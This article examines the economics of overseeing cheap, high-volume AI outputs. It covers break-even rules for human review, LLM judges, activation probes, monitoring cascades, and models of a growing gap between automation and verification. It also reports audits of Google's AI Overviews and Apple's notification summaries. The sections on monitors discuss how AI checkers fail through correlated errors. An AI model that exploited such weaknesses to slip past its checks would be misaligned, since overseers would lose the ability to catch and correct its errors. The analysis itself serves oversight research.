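# Oversight of AI uses too cheap to supervise

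## What makes a use of AI too cheap to supervise

A use of AI is too cheap to supervise when checking each output would cost more than it saves. Companies now give language models many tasks worth a fraction of a cent each, such as summarising phone notifications, tagging catalogue items, sorting incoming messages and drafting routine replies. A firm can afford millions of these runs, but having a person review a result costs far more than producing it, so most results go out without anyone looking at them. Such uses account for much of the long tail of AI, the many uses that are each small or low in value but together make up a large volume. Monitoring means any routine check on what a model does in use, whether by people or software.

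### One reply, from request to customer

An online kitchenware shop might use a model to draft its replies to customers. A customer writes to ask whether they can still return a frying pan they bought five weeks ago. The shop's help-desk software adds the order record, the returns policy and a few lines of instructions to the message, and sends it all to the company that runs the model. The model writes four or five sentences, the software emails them, and the customer either posts the pan back or keeps it. Suppose the shop allows sixty days for this order, but the reply says the return period ended after thirty.

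The shop is the deployer, meaning the firm, agency or person that uses a model in a product or task. It knows its own policy and can most easily hold back a reply before the customer sees it. The provider, the company that develops the model or serves it to others, could also screen the reply, since it is generated on the provider's machines. A provider sees traffic from many deployers and is well placed to look for abuse or dangerous content. But it cannot tell whether the shop's order record is right, and it has little reason to check a reply about one frying pan.

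The platform, here the firm that sells the help-desk software, sits between the two. It could compare replies across hundreds of shops and notice a sudden rise in refused returns. The customer reads every reply at no cost to anyone else, but probably wrote in because they don't know the policy. An outside auditor, perhaps a researcher or a regulator, can send the system test questions or ask the shop for a sample of its logs, but usually does so long after the customer has given up on the refund.

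### The break-even rule

Whether it pays to have someone read the reply before it goes out depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Review pays only if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The left side is the loss that one review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives *c* / (*p* × *d*), the smallest loss per error that justifies reading everything.

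At current prices, producing an output costs far less than paying someone to read it. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Willison's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, about a tenth of the launch price Willison had noted for the same tier in June. According to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), OpenAI describes the rates as permanent and aims Luna at summarisation, extraction and straightforward questions. CostBench's price tracker, *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, still listed the same rates on 10 October 2026, with half off for jobs that can wait for batch processing.

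If the shop's request runs to 1,000 input tokens and the reply to 200 output tokens, the input and output cost $0.0001 each, or $0.0002 together. At that rate, fifty exchanges cost a cent. A single exchange of the same length would cost two cents on GPT-6 Astra, which Willison lists at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a scenario of a customer-service system much like the shop's, in which a senior agent takes 30 seconds to review a draft and costs the firm $50 an hour, including overheads. Each review therefore costs about $0.42, roughly 2,000 times what Luna charges for the reply and 20 times what Astra charges. Thirty seconds may be too short, since 200 tokens make about 150 words and the agent may also need to open the order. With a reviewer at $10 an hour, each review would still cost about eight cents,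 some 400 times the price of the Luna reply.

With a 1 percent error rate and a reviewer who never misses, reading every reply pays only if an error costs more than $42. The threshold moves a good deal with the other two quantities:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Loss per error above which review pays, if the reviewer catches every error | The same, if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
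| 0.1% | $417 | $833 |
| 1% | $42 | $83 |
| 2% | $21 | $42 |
| 5% | $8 | $17 |

A more accurate model makes review harder to justify. If the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an error must do ten times as much harm for review to be worthwhile, but the errors that remain are no less harmful to the people who receive them.

The rule does not include the price of tokens. An output that costs $0.0002 is well worth reading if it can do $5,000 of damage. Munigety assumes an error rate of 2 percent and a loss of $50 for each draft that reaches the customer with the wrong name in it. At those figures, a thousand unmonitored replies lose the firm an expected $1,000. Having the senior agent read them all would cost about $420, so even complete human review would pay. This result depends on the $50 figure, which Munigety considers plausible for firms selling software to other businesses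 but did not measure. At $15 per error, a guess that might suit a kitchenware shop better, the expected loss falls to $300 and the review no longer pays.

Cheap tokens also make it worthwhile to use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) named the classification of customer interactions as work that lower prices make economical to run broadly, and quoted a customer who called the previous Luna model "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter". If sorting a message is worth one cent to a shop, the shop won't pay 42 cents to have someone check the result. But sorting costs only $0.0002 a message, so the shop still gains by doing it without review. OpenAI's announcement does tell businesses to weigh the cost of error and run evaluations, but as a way of choosing which model to use for a step, so a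 shop can follow that advice without ever looking at a live reply.

### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

Factories faced the same problem with bolts and castings. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, gave an answer in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* summarises his answer as the all-or-none rule. Let *p* be the average fraction of incoming parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that fails because of a bad part. Under the rule, a factory inspects no parts if *p* is below *k*₁/*k*₂ and every part if *p* is above it.

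The cheapest choice is to inspect either every part or none, because the average cost per part changes linearly with the fraction inspected. If the factory inspects a fraction *f* of its parts, each part costs on average *f* × *k*₁ for inspection plus (1 − *f*) × *p* × *k*₂ for the repairs that uninspected parts cause, leaving aside the price of replacements. Raising *f* either always increases this sum or always reduces it. Inspecting one part in ten therefore produces a tenth of the saving or loss from inspecting them all. Deming accordingly opposed acceptance sampling, in which a buyer accepts or refuses a shipment after inspecting a few pieces.

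With a perfect reviewer, the break-even rule becomes Deming's rule, with the cost of review in place of the cost of inspection and the loss from an error in place of the cost of repair. On Munigety's figures, review breaks even at an error rate of $0.42 divided by $50, or about 0.8 percent. The assumed error rate is 2 percent, so review would be worth its cost.

Deming's rule assumes conditions that factories can often meet but that mostly don't hold for a shop using a language model. It assumes that the factory tests the finished product and repairs any fault caused by a bad part before a buyer receives it. The shop's emailed reply gets no final test. The rule also assumes that good parts are available to replace bad ones. The shop can run the model again, but it may well make the same mistake, and so may a rival's model. Researchers use the term "correlated errors" for mistakes that several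 models or deployments make on the same inputs.

The rule also applies to a single model call, but many AI products chain several together. If ten calls each go wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, and any one mistake spoils the result, nearly 10 percent of results are bad. A 30-second review of the final result would then be worth its cost if a bad result causes a loss of about $4.40 or more, which is a fair argument for putting a scarce reviewer at the end of a chain.

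The most awkward condition is that the factory already knows *p*. In SPC for Excel's account, *p* comes from a control chart, a running record of how many incoming parts are defective. A deployer that reads no outputs has no such record, so it cannot tell which side of the tipping point it is on or whether its decision not to look is justified. It would have to read some outputs to find out. Sampling therefore makes sense as a way of measuring *p*, even though it is a poor way of catching errors.

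### Small losses, rare losses and other people's losses

Firms may call a use too cheap to supervise for quite different reasons, and the break-even rule treats them all alike.

Sometimes the loss from errors is small. If a model tags a navy apron as black, a few shoppers who filter by colour won't find it. Suppose one tag in a hundred is wrong and each wrong tag costs the shop five cents. A million tags would then lose the shop $500, while reading them all would cost more than $400,000, so nobody should read them. A cheaper check could still be worthwhile. The expected loss is $0.0005 per tag, so software that caught most errors for $0.0002 per tag would save more than it cost.

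Other losses are large but rare. Suppose a customer asks whether a glass dish can go on a gas flame and is wrongly told that it can. If a mistake this serious occurs once in 100,000 replies and costs $20,000, the expected loss is 20 cents per reply. That is less than the 42 cents for a review, so by the rule the shop should not review any replies. But if the true rate is one in 40,000, the expected loss is 50 cents and review is worth its cost. No shop of ordinary size can learn from experience which of the two rates it faces. The errors may also occur together, because a misleading line in the catalogue would produce the same wrong answer for everyone who asks about that dish.

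An average over all replies is misleading in such a case. If questions about heat and safety make up 1 percent of the messages and account for all the dangerous mistakes, then one in 1,000 replies to those questions contains a dangerous mistake. The expected loss is $20 for each of these replies, and reviewing only them saves nearly fifty times what it costs. Many uses of AI that look too cheap to supervise similarly contain a small share of replies well worth reviewing among a large number that are not.

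In the frying pan case, the customer loses the price of the pan, and the shop loses nothing unless the customer complains. The customer's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. A shop that leaves this loss out of *L* will find review unprofitable at almost any error rate.

### Ways of monitoring

The costs calculated above are for human review, in which a person reads an output and judges it. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists human review among the less visible costs of AI in companies, along with approvals, testing and audit trails, and reports that manual controls can become a bottleneck. Slater-Robins also thinks that companies probably spend more on tokens and licences than on governance. If that is right, staff can be reading only a small fraction of the short outputs, since reading them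 all would cost far more than the tokens.

In a sampled audit, someone checks a chosen fraction of outputs to estimate the error rate across all of them. The cost is usually measured as monitoring overhead, which is the cost of monitoring as a share of the cost of running the monitored model. By that measure, even light sampling by people looks expensive. Reading one Luna reply in a thousand costs about twice as much as generating all thousand. To keep the overhead to 10 percent, the shop could read only about one reply in 21,000.

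An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade the output of another model. If the shop had Luna grade its own replies, and the judge read the exchange plus 300 tokens of instructions and answered in 50 tokens, each grade would cost only about $0.000175, though that is an overhead of nearly 90 percent. Correlated errors are a more serious worry than cost, because a judge that misreads the returns policy in the same way as the drafting model will pass the bad reply.

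An activation probe is cheaper still. It is a very small classifier that reads the internal state a model has already computed while answering, so it adds almost no computation. Only whoever runs the model has access to that state, so a shop that rents Luna from OpenAI would depend on OpenAI to run the probe. A shop that runs an openly published model on its own machines could train one itself.

These methods can be combined into a cascade, a chain of monitors in which a cheap one screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Munigety's scenario works this way. A monitor built, like a probe, from features of the model's internal state checks every draft, and the senior agent reads only the drafts it flags. In the best configuration, the expected cost fell from $1,000 per thousand queries to $8.96. Munigety's formula includes the agent's time on sound drafts but not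 on the faulty ones the monitor correctly flags. Adding that time roughly doubles the figure to about $17, which is still very little.

The detection rates should be trusted less than the bookkeeping. They come from GPT-2 small, a tiny and outdated model, on sentences built from 16 names, seven places and seven objects. In the calibration test, the monitor had to separate sentences where a given name was the right answer from sentences that did not contain the name, which is much easier than noticing that a reply addresses the wrong person.

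How well any cascade works depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty or harmful. Munigety's monitor, used alone, flagged about 4 percent of sound cases as faulty once the wording of the sentences changed. At that rate, a thousand replies with 20 faulty ones would produce about 39 false alarms and 20 real ones, which an agent can get through in half an hour. If only one of the thousand were faulty, the agent would read about 40 sound drafts to find it, and might stop reading carefully well before then.

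User complaints are the cheapest check because customers do the work unpaid, and providers use them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of factual accuracy that draws on real, anonymized conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Such a collection contains many errors that people notice and care about, but it misses errors that users believe, such as the one in the reply about the frying pan.

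## Economic models of when checking pays

A firm can use the break-even rule to decide whether to review its outputs at today's prices. Economists have also modeled how much checking a whole economy will do as AI gets cheaper. The most ambitious model comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. They conclude that people's capacity to check AI output will limit growth more than the supply of AI, and that firms left to themselves will deploy large amounts of AI whose work nobody checks.

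### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues give every task in the economy two costs. The cost to automate it is

*H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

Here *H* stands for how much information the task involves, *K* for computing power, *A* for public knowledge and *P* for a firm's private knowledge, such as its logs and customer records. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify the result is

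*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the wage of someone able to judge the work, *t* is the time before events show whether the work was right, and *S* is that person's stock of experience. A coding error may come to light in milliseconds, while a venture investment can take years to go bad. Experience divides the cost because a seasoned judge can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. Seasoned judges also charge more, though. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much and costs 1.4 times as much per verified task.

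In the paper's model, computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but has no effect on the cost of verifying it. Most of the paper's results follow from that difference.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget *B*, the most it would pay to be sure. For a shop's reply to a customer, *B* is roughly the left side of the break-even rule, the loss that one review prevents on average. The two thresholds divide all work into four zones:

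| | Verifying costs less than *B* | Verifying costs more than *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Automating costs less than the wage | Safe industrial zone: machines do the work and people can afford to check it | Runaway risk zone: machines do the work and nobody can afford to check it |
| Automating costs more than the wage | Artisan zone: people do the work and can afford to check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and checking it costs too much |

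Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share they can afford to verify. This gap can understate the "runaway risk zone", the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate but not to verify. If firms can automate 60 percent of tasks and verify 50 percent, but only 30 percent fall in both groups, the gap is 10 points while 30 percent of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge this, and use the gap as a gauge because it converges with the size of the zone once AI can do nearly everything.

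They expect the gap to widen because more computing power makes more tasks worth automating, while people lose the experience they need for checking as AI takes over the junior work that used to provide it. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend on practice eventually halves their experience and, at a fixed wage, doubles the cost to verify. This is a serious worry for surgery or software security, but much less so for comparing an email with a returns policy, which a new employee can learn to do in an afternoon.

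The formula for verification also fits long projects better than cheap outputs. It counts waiting time, *t*, as a cost because a firm remains exposed to an error until someone discovers it. But a customer who believes a false reply that the return period has ended may never learn otherwise. In that case *t* has no limit and the formula makes verification infinitely expensive, even though a help-desk agent with the order record could settle the question in 30 seconds. Such replies still tend to fall in the runaway risk zone, but only because they fail the break-even rule.

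### Why firms deploy without checking

The shop in the earlier example pays $0.0002 to sort a message, and the sorting is worth a cent to it. If one message in a hundred goes to the wrong queue and each delay costs the customer $2, then over a million messages the shop gains $9,800 and its customers lose $20,000. The shop has no reason to stop, since none of the loss falls on it.

Even if the shop had to compensate everyone for the delays, human review would not be worth its cost, because a 42-cent review would prevent an average loss of two cents. The shop would instead look for a much cheaper check or give up the automatic sorting. Making deployers pay for harm can therefore reduce the harm without adding any human review.

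Catalini and colleagues call such losses a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty work looks just like good work when it arrives. They calculate its size as

(1 − τ) × (1 − *s*) × *N*

where *N* is the amount of AI labour in use, *s* is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and τ is alignment, the degree to which the AI does what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a million tasks, a verifiable share of 30 percent and an alignment of 0.98, the hidden cost is equivalent to 14,000 tasks. It doubles when volume doubles, even if the AI gets no worse.

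In the economic model, alignment also decays at a rate proportional to the gap unless people keep working to restore it. That is hard to picture for an AI that tags aprons, which doesn't change unless its provider updates it. Its error rate could still rise because the catalogue changes, and a shop that never checks the tags would miss that too.

Catalini and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that AI labour is productive only where verification is affordable. If 99 of every 100 unchecked replies to customers are right, the customers who received those 99 were helped, but none of those replies count as output in the model. The paper's bleakest prediction is a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity booms while people get little from it. This prediction depends heavily on the assumption and is much less plausible for simple tasks that AI mostly gets right.

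Their account of the firm's own decision needs fewer assumptions. Each firm chooses the verification budget that minimises the sum of its verification spending and the part of the hidden cost it has to pay. If it pays none of the hidden cost, it verifies as little as it can. The best budget for the firm rises with its liability and its volume of AI work, and falls as alignment improves.

Volume does not affect the break-even rule, because reading twice as many replies costs twice as much. It does matter in Catalini and colleagues' formula, where verification spending does not grow with the number of outputs. This assumption fits a probe or a piece of software that someone builds once and runs on every output. A provider serving thousands of shops could justify building one even if no single shop could.

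Firms also learn from each other's checking, through shared tools and known failures, so each has a reason to leave the checking to others. Catalini and colleagues show that deployers check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm their errors cause. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the effort and nothing else changes, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm puts in a tenth of the ideal effort.

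Unchecked output can waste people's time even when it is correct. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes this problem in research, where an author structures an argument once but every reader and reviewer who wants to rely on it has to verify it again. On a smaller scale, if 1,000 employees in an office each spend ten seconds wondering whether an automatic summary is right, they lose nearly three hours in total, when one person could have checked it in half a minute.

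Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the shortcuts in software that programmers must later fix. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* quotes his warning that "at some point, it'll come due". The comparison works for faulty code that other code depends on, but not for a wrong colour tag, which costs the shop a few cents in lost sales each month without ever coming due all at once.

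### How far the conclusion depends on human time

Catalini and colleagues did not fit their model to data. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and use illustrative numbers for their charts. To show how fast automation is advancing, they cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which the best accuracy rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in a year. But software tests grade SWE-bench answers automatically, so the example comes from a field where much of the verification is cheap.

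They link verification to human time partly by definition. Once software can perform a check, such as a test that a program must pass, they count it as execution rather than verification, so only human work is left as verification.

The model also covers firms that use AI to check AI. The cost to verify is then the lower of the human cost and ξ / *K*, where ξ is the amount of computation a check requires and *K* is computing power. More computing power can therefore reduce the cost to verify as well as the cost to automate. If it grows without limit, firms can eventually afford to verify everything they automate, and the gap closes.

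The authors think AI checking creates false confidence, because correlated errors will lead the firm to believe it has verified work that it hasn't. In their equations, AI checking multiplies the rate at which alignment decays by a "correlation penalty", which they assume to be much larger than one. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) supports part of this argument, because it holds that models checking themselves cannot detect errors they make consistently. It adds that even a perfect automatic check would leave no person responsible for the result. It still recommends letting AI flag doubtful outputs for people to review.

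Whether AI checking slows or speeds the decay of alignment depends on the size of the penalty, which Catalini and colleagues do not estimate. Alignment decays in proportion to the gap times the penalty. If AI checking shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.05, for example, alignment decays faster than before only if the penalty exceeds eight. Experiments on LLM judges are needed to measure how closely the errors of real models match.

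The value of an AI checker also depends on what it replaces. A shop that replaces an attentive agent with a checker that has the drafting model's blind spots will miss errors the agent would have caught. But most cheap outputs get no check at all, and for those, catching even half the errors is an improvement. The checker then does harm only if the shop trusts it too much, perhaps by automating riskier questions or ignoring complaints.

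Better tools can also let people check more AI work in the same time. In Farsight's 2026 interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls for tools that condense AI behaviour into signals people can audit, much as a cockpit does for a pilot. Munigety's cascade is a modest example. It flags roughly 59 drafts in every thousand, and a human agent who reads only those can cover about 17 times as many replies as one who reads them all.

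Some routine work takes hardly any human time to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) classifies tasks by how novel they are and how far software can check the results. Human effort on routine tasks stays roughly constant as the amount of work grows if the check is automatic, but rises in proportion to the work if there is no automatic check, as with boilerplate writing and standard reports. The long tail contains plenty of both kinds. Ordinary software could compare the return period in the frying pan reply with the one in the order record, but it could not easily tell whether a summary of someone's notifications left out an important one.

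People can also check lightly. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker decides whether to use AI and how deeply to check its output, and redoes the task if the check finds an error. Obvious errors are easy to find, while deeper checks require recomputing the answer or consulting an expert. One of the paper's example cost functions is *x* + *x*²/2, where *x* is the depth of the check from 0 to 1, so the marginal cost of depth is 1 + *x*, which rises from 1 to 2. If the benefit per unit of depth is constant, the worker should skip the check when that benefit is below 1, check fully when it is above 2, and stop partway in between. Deming's all-or-none rule leaves no room for partial checking because its costs are linear. A five-second glance at each reply, costing about seven cents, may therefore be worthwhile where a 30-second review is not.

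### Sampling and retraining when little is at stake

The best case against routine checking draws on an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people need to care only about average behaviour over a long period. They can then train a system on the decisions it actually faces. If conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on fresh data will correct it before the losses become serious. Although Christiano wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem for research and was not advising firms on monitoring, the reasoning fits many cheap uses of AI.

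Suppose an agent at the kitchenware shop reads 1,000 of its next million replies, at a cost of about $420. If 1 percent of replies misstate the return period, the agent should find around ten of them, and someone can then correct the instruction responsible. Over another million replies, the uncorrected mistake would cost $150,000 at $15 per error. The break-even rule counts only the value of catching an error in the reply being reviewed, so it undervalues a sample that leads to a repair, which prevents every later error of the same kind. Correlated errors make sampling more useful here, because one correction can remove thousands of them.

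Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × *k* × √*T*

Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision falls towards zero. However, the worst possible total loss is ρ × *T*, and if the constant is one, the bound is lower than this only when *T* is larger than *k*², the square of the delay. For a shop that learns from its errors after every 100 replies, that takes more than 10,000 replies, and for one that learns after every 1,000, more than a million. Actual losses may be far below the bound. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple, bowl-shaped loss functions, and Christiano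 offers informal reasons to expect something similar from neural networks.

Christiano's derivation starts from a perfect measure of how good each output is, which he admits is out of reach. The argument covers a real deployment only if someone looks at outputs and can recognise a bad one. It does not cover a deployment that nobody watches, where even small errors go uncorrected and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

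The errors must also be reversible. A shop that discovers the frying pan mistake can write to the affected customers and honour their refunds, if it has kept the replies. It cannot undo a burn from a glass dish that shattered over a gas flame, so a reply that could cause such a burn is not low-stakes, however cheap it was to produce.

Finally, losses must add up without compounding, as those from wrong colour tags mostly do. This condition fails when one output is used to produce another, as when a model summarises earlier summaries or a firm trains a new model on unchecked replies. Christiano himself warns that things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" with AI that people cannot understand.

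Losses that are small for each deployer can also add up to a large total. If a provider's update introduces a mistake into 1 percent of replies, and a shop sending 1,000 replies a day takes ten days to notice, that shop's customers lose $1,500 at $15 per error. If 5,000 similar shops use the same model, the total is $7.5 million. The stakes look low to each shop, but *k* should count every reply the model writes, across all shops, before anyone corrects the mistake.

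### Rare audits with large penalties

A regulator might not need routine checks if careless deployers faced a large enough penalty on the rare occasions when they were caught. This idea goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treats crimes, like pollution, as activities that harm other people, and looks for the level of enforcement that minimises society's total loss. Catching more offenders requires more police and courts, while a larger fine need not cost much more to collect.

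An offender who cares only about average outcomes compares the gain from the offence with the chance of getting caught multiplied by the fine. An authority can therefore halve the chance, double the fine and deter just as well. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) quotes an essay in which Becker concludes that the cheapest policy would lower the chance of punishment "arbitrarily close to zero" and raise the fine to match. The paper applies the idea to a factory that saves money by exceeding an emissions limit and faces an occasional audit, much like a firm that saves money by not monitoring its AI.

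Suppose 10,000 shops use AI to answer customers. Decent monitoring would cost each shop $2,000 a year and save its customers $15,000. An audit costs the regulator $5,000, so auditing every shop would cost $50 million a year. Auditing one shop in a hundred would cost only $500,000, and any fine above $200,000 for failing to monitor would then make monitoring cheaper for a shop than risking the fine. If every shop starts monitoring, they spend $20 million a year and save their customers $150 million.

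The fine does not replace the shop's own monitoring. It can only persuade the shop to start looking.

Many shops could not pay $200,000. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list bankruptcy among the standard reasons the policy may fail. If a typical shop can pay at most $50,000, a larger fine adds no deterrence, and the regulator must audit at least 4 percent of shops, at a cost of $2 million. That is still far cheaper than auditing them all. But a deployer with only $2,000 in assets would need an audit every year, and anyone with a laptop can now run a high-volume AI service.

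Large fines also make auditors' mistakes expensive. If auditors wrongly fault 2 percent of the careful shops they visit, two innocent shops a year would each face the $200,000 fine in this example. Courts and voters may reject penalties so far out of proportion to a botched refund. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, which would be a reason against very rare audits. Dhami and al-Nowaihi found that Becker's result also holds under two theories of choice under risk that fit people's behaviour better than the standard economic one, so the practical obstacles are more serious than doubts about the theory.

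Lawsuits avoid the cost of a regulator but depend on victims to discover the harm. Suppose one in ten customers who get the wrong answer about a frying pan finds out, and one in 1,000 of those sues. Only one error in 10,000 then leads to a claim. If the court awards the customer's $15 loss, the shop pays an average of $0.0015 per error. To make the shop pay the full $15 on average, the court would have to award $150,000 per claim. Collective lawsuits can combine small claims, but someone first has to notice the pattern, and errors leave little trace when victims believe them.

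An audit can find those errors if the shop has kept its replies. Catalini and colleagues also favour liability and insurance, and they want governments to require standard incident reports and auditable records because insurers cannot price a risk without data on it. Without a duty to keep records, a careless deployer would be safest deleting everything.

### What the models can settle

Economic models are good at establishing conclusions that depend on the direction of an incentive, not its strength, because these hold for almost any numbers. For example, a deployer that bears only part of the losses from its errors will tend to check less than society would want, and no fine will deter a failure that nobody can detect.

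The models don't specify the quantities that determine whether a particular use is worth having, or how much of the long tail lies in the runaway risk zone. In the message-sorting example, customers lost twice as much as the shop gained because each misdirected message cost them $2. If each had cost them 50 cents, they would have lost $5,000 against the shop's gain of $9,800, and the unchecked system would have been worth running. The cost per misdirected message has to come from records of what goes wrong when nobody reviews the output. Similarly, evidence that the gap is widening has to come from the prices of running models and of checking them.

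## Audits and incident reports of unreviewed AI output

Audits and incident reports show what goes wrong when nobody reads AI output before it goes out. In an audit, someone chooses a set of test inputs and grades every answer, which gives an error rate only for inputs like those. An incident report describes a failure that somebody noticed, and can show how it happened and whom it harmed. Incident reports can't provide an error rate because nobody counted the correct outputs or the unnoticed failures.

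Outsiders can most easily audit products that anyone can query and whose answers can be checked against public sources. A tester can check a museum's opening date in an encyclopedia, but needs a kitchenware shop's order records to know which of the shop's replies are right. Search summaries, phone notifications and answers about elections have therefore had much more outside testing than a shop's help desk is likely to get.

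### Google's AI Overviews

For many searches, Google shows an AI Overview, a short machine-written answer, above the usual links. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often these answers are right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The answers were correct 85 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the Times article.

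The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test models. In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports that software ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages the overview cited. One LLM judge, GPT-5, compared the overview with the known answer. Another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, assessed whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked the judges on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, for example, the support judge produced no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives.

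Oumi could assess whether the links supported 1,609 of Google's February overviews. Of these, 39 percent were correct and fully supported, and another 52 percent were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. On the 158 questions with usable results from both rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct but not fully supported, and therefore harder to check, rose from 37 to 56 percent.

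The comparison between the two models depends on about 30 answers out of 158. Oumi also assumed that Google's model received only the passages it cited, along with page titles and addresses. If the model received the full pages, some of the claims that Oumi marked as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on those pages.

The best-known number from the test is an extrapolation. The Star reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search shows an overview, and Oumi's software often had to repeat a search to get one. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives an upper figure of 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million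 an hour, which matches the same calculation if half of all searches show an overview.

The calculation also assumes that people's searches are as hard as the test questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had answered it wrong. Google objects that the test contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb has a fair reply to the first objection, since Gemini models score within about 3 points of the same result on a version of the test that Google corrected. The second objection is stronger. If 1 percent of real overviews were wrong and half of searches showed an overview, Google would produce about 3 million wrong answers an hour, roughly an eighteenth of the 51 million.

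Oumi's rate could also be too low, because the correctness judge graded only the answer to the question, not the other facts in the overview.

The test gives a rough value of *p* in the break-even rule for hard questions, but it doesn't measure *L*. One of the errors described in The Star gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's museum opened, which probably harmed nobody. In another case, a data analyst in Toronto read that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, and he caught the error because a headline directly underneath mentioned the death. The Decoder adds that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, so the test cannot show whether the overviews leave them worse informed.

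### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's devices summarise notifications, messages and emails with a small model that runs on the device, so Apple does not see what the model writes. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics presents an audit it ran through Apple's interface for app developers. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the experiments in more detail.

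In the first experiment, the auditors wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise each version ten times. The 8,000 summaries mentioned ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the character was white, 64 percent when Black, 86 percent when Hispanic and 89 percent when Asian.

Almost none of these summaries is wrong by itself. A summary has to leave something out, so a reviewer who saw one that dropped "white" or kept "Asian" would have no reason to object. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of outputs for matched inputs. Human review of each summary before it went out would miss this failure, even if the review were free.

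In other experiments, the auditors looked for false statements. They built more than 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. The model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77 percent of summaries, and 67 percent of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. Random guessing would match the stereotype about half the time.

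In 900 further scenarios about traits such as religion, disability and sexual orientation, the model invented a connection 15 percent of the time, and 72 percent of those inventions matched a common prejudice. In one case, the original text did not identify which of two clients had tested positive, but the summary attributed the result to the gay client.

AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's. It invented connections in 6 percent of cases, and 59 percent of those followed stereotypes. Across 900 scenarios, Gemma3-1B produced about 32 stereotyped inventions, compared with about 97 for Apple's model. The need to fit the model into a phone therefore does not alone explain the error rate of Apple's model.

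These rates don't measure how many of an iPhone owner's notifications are wrong. Gigabeat's *Apple Intelligence reveals biases in AI notifications* quotes AI Forensics' caution that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions", and AppleInsider stresses that the auditors made the texts ambiguous on purpose. The 15 percent rate applies only to ambiguous messages like these. If one real message in 1,000 were that ambiguous, the model would invent about 150 connections per million summaries. Apple has also introduced a third generation of its models, so the rates may differ on a current phone.

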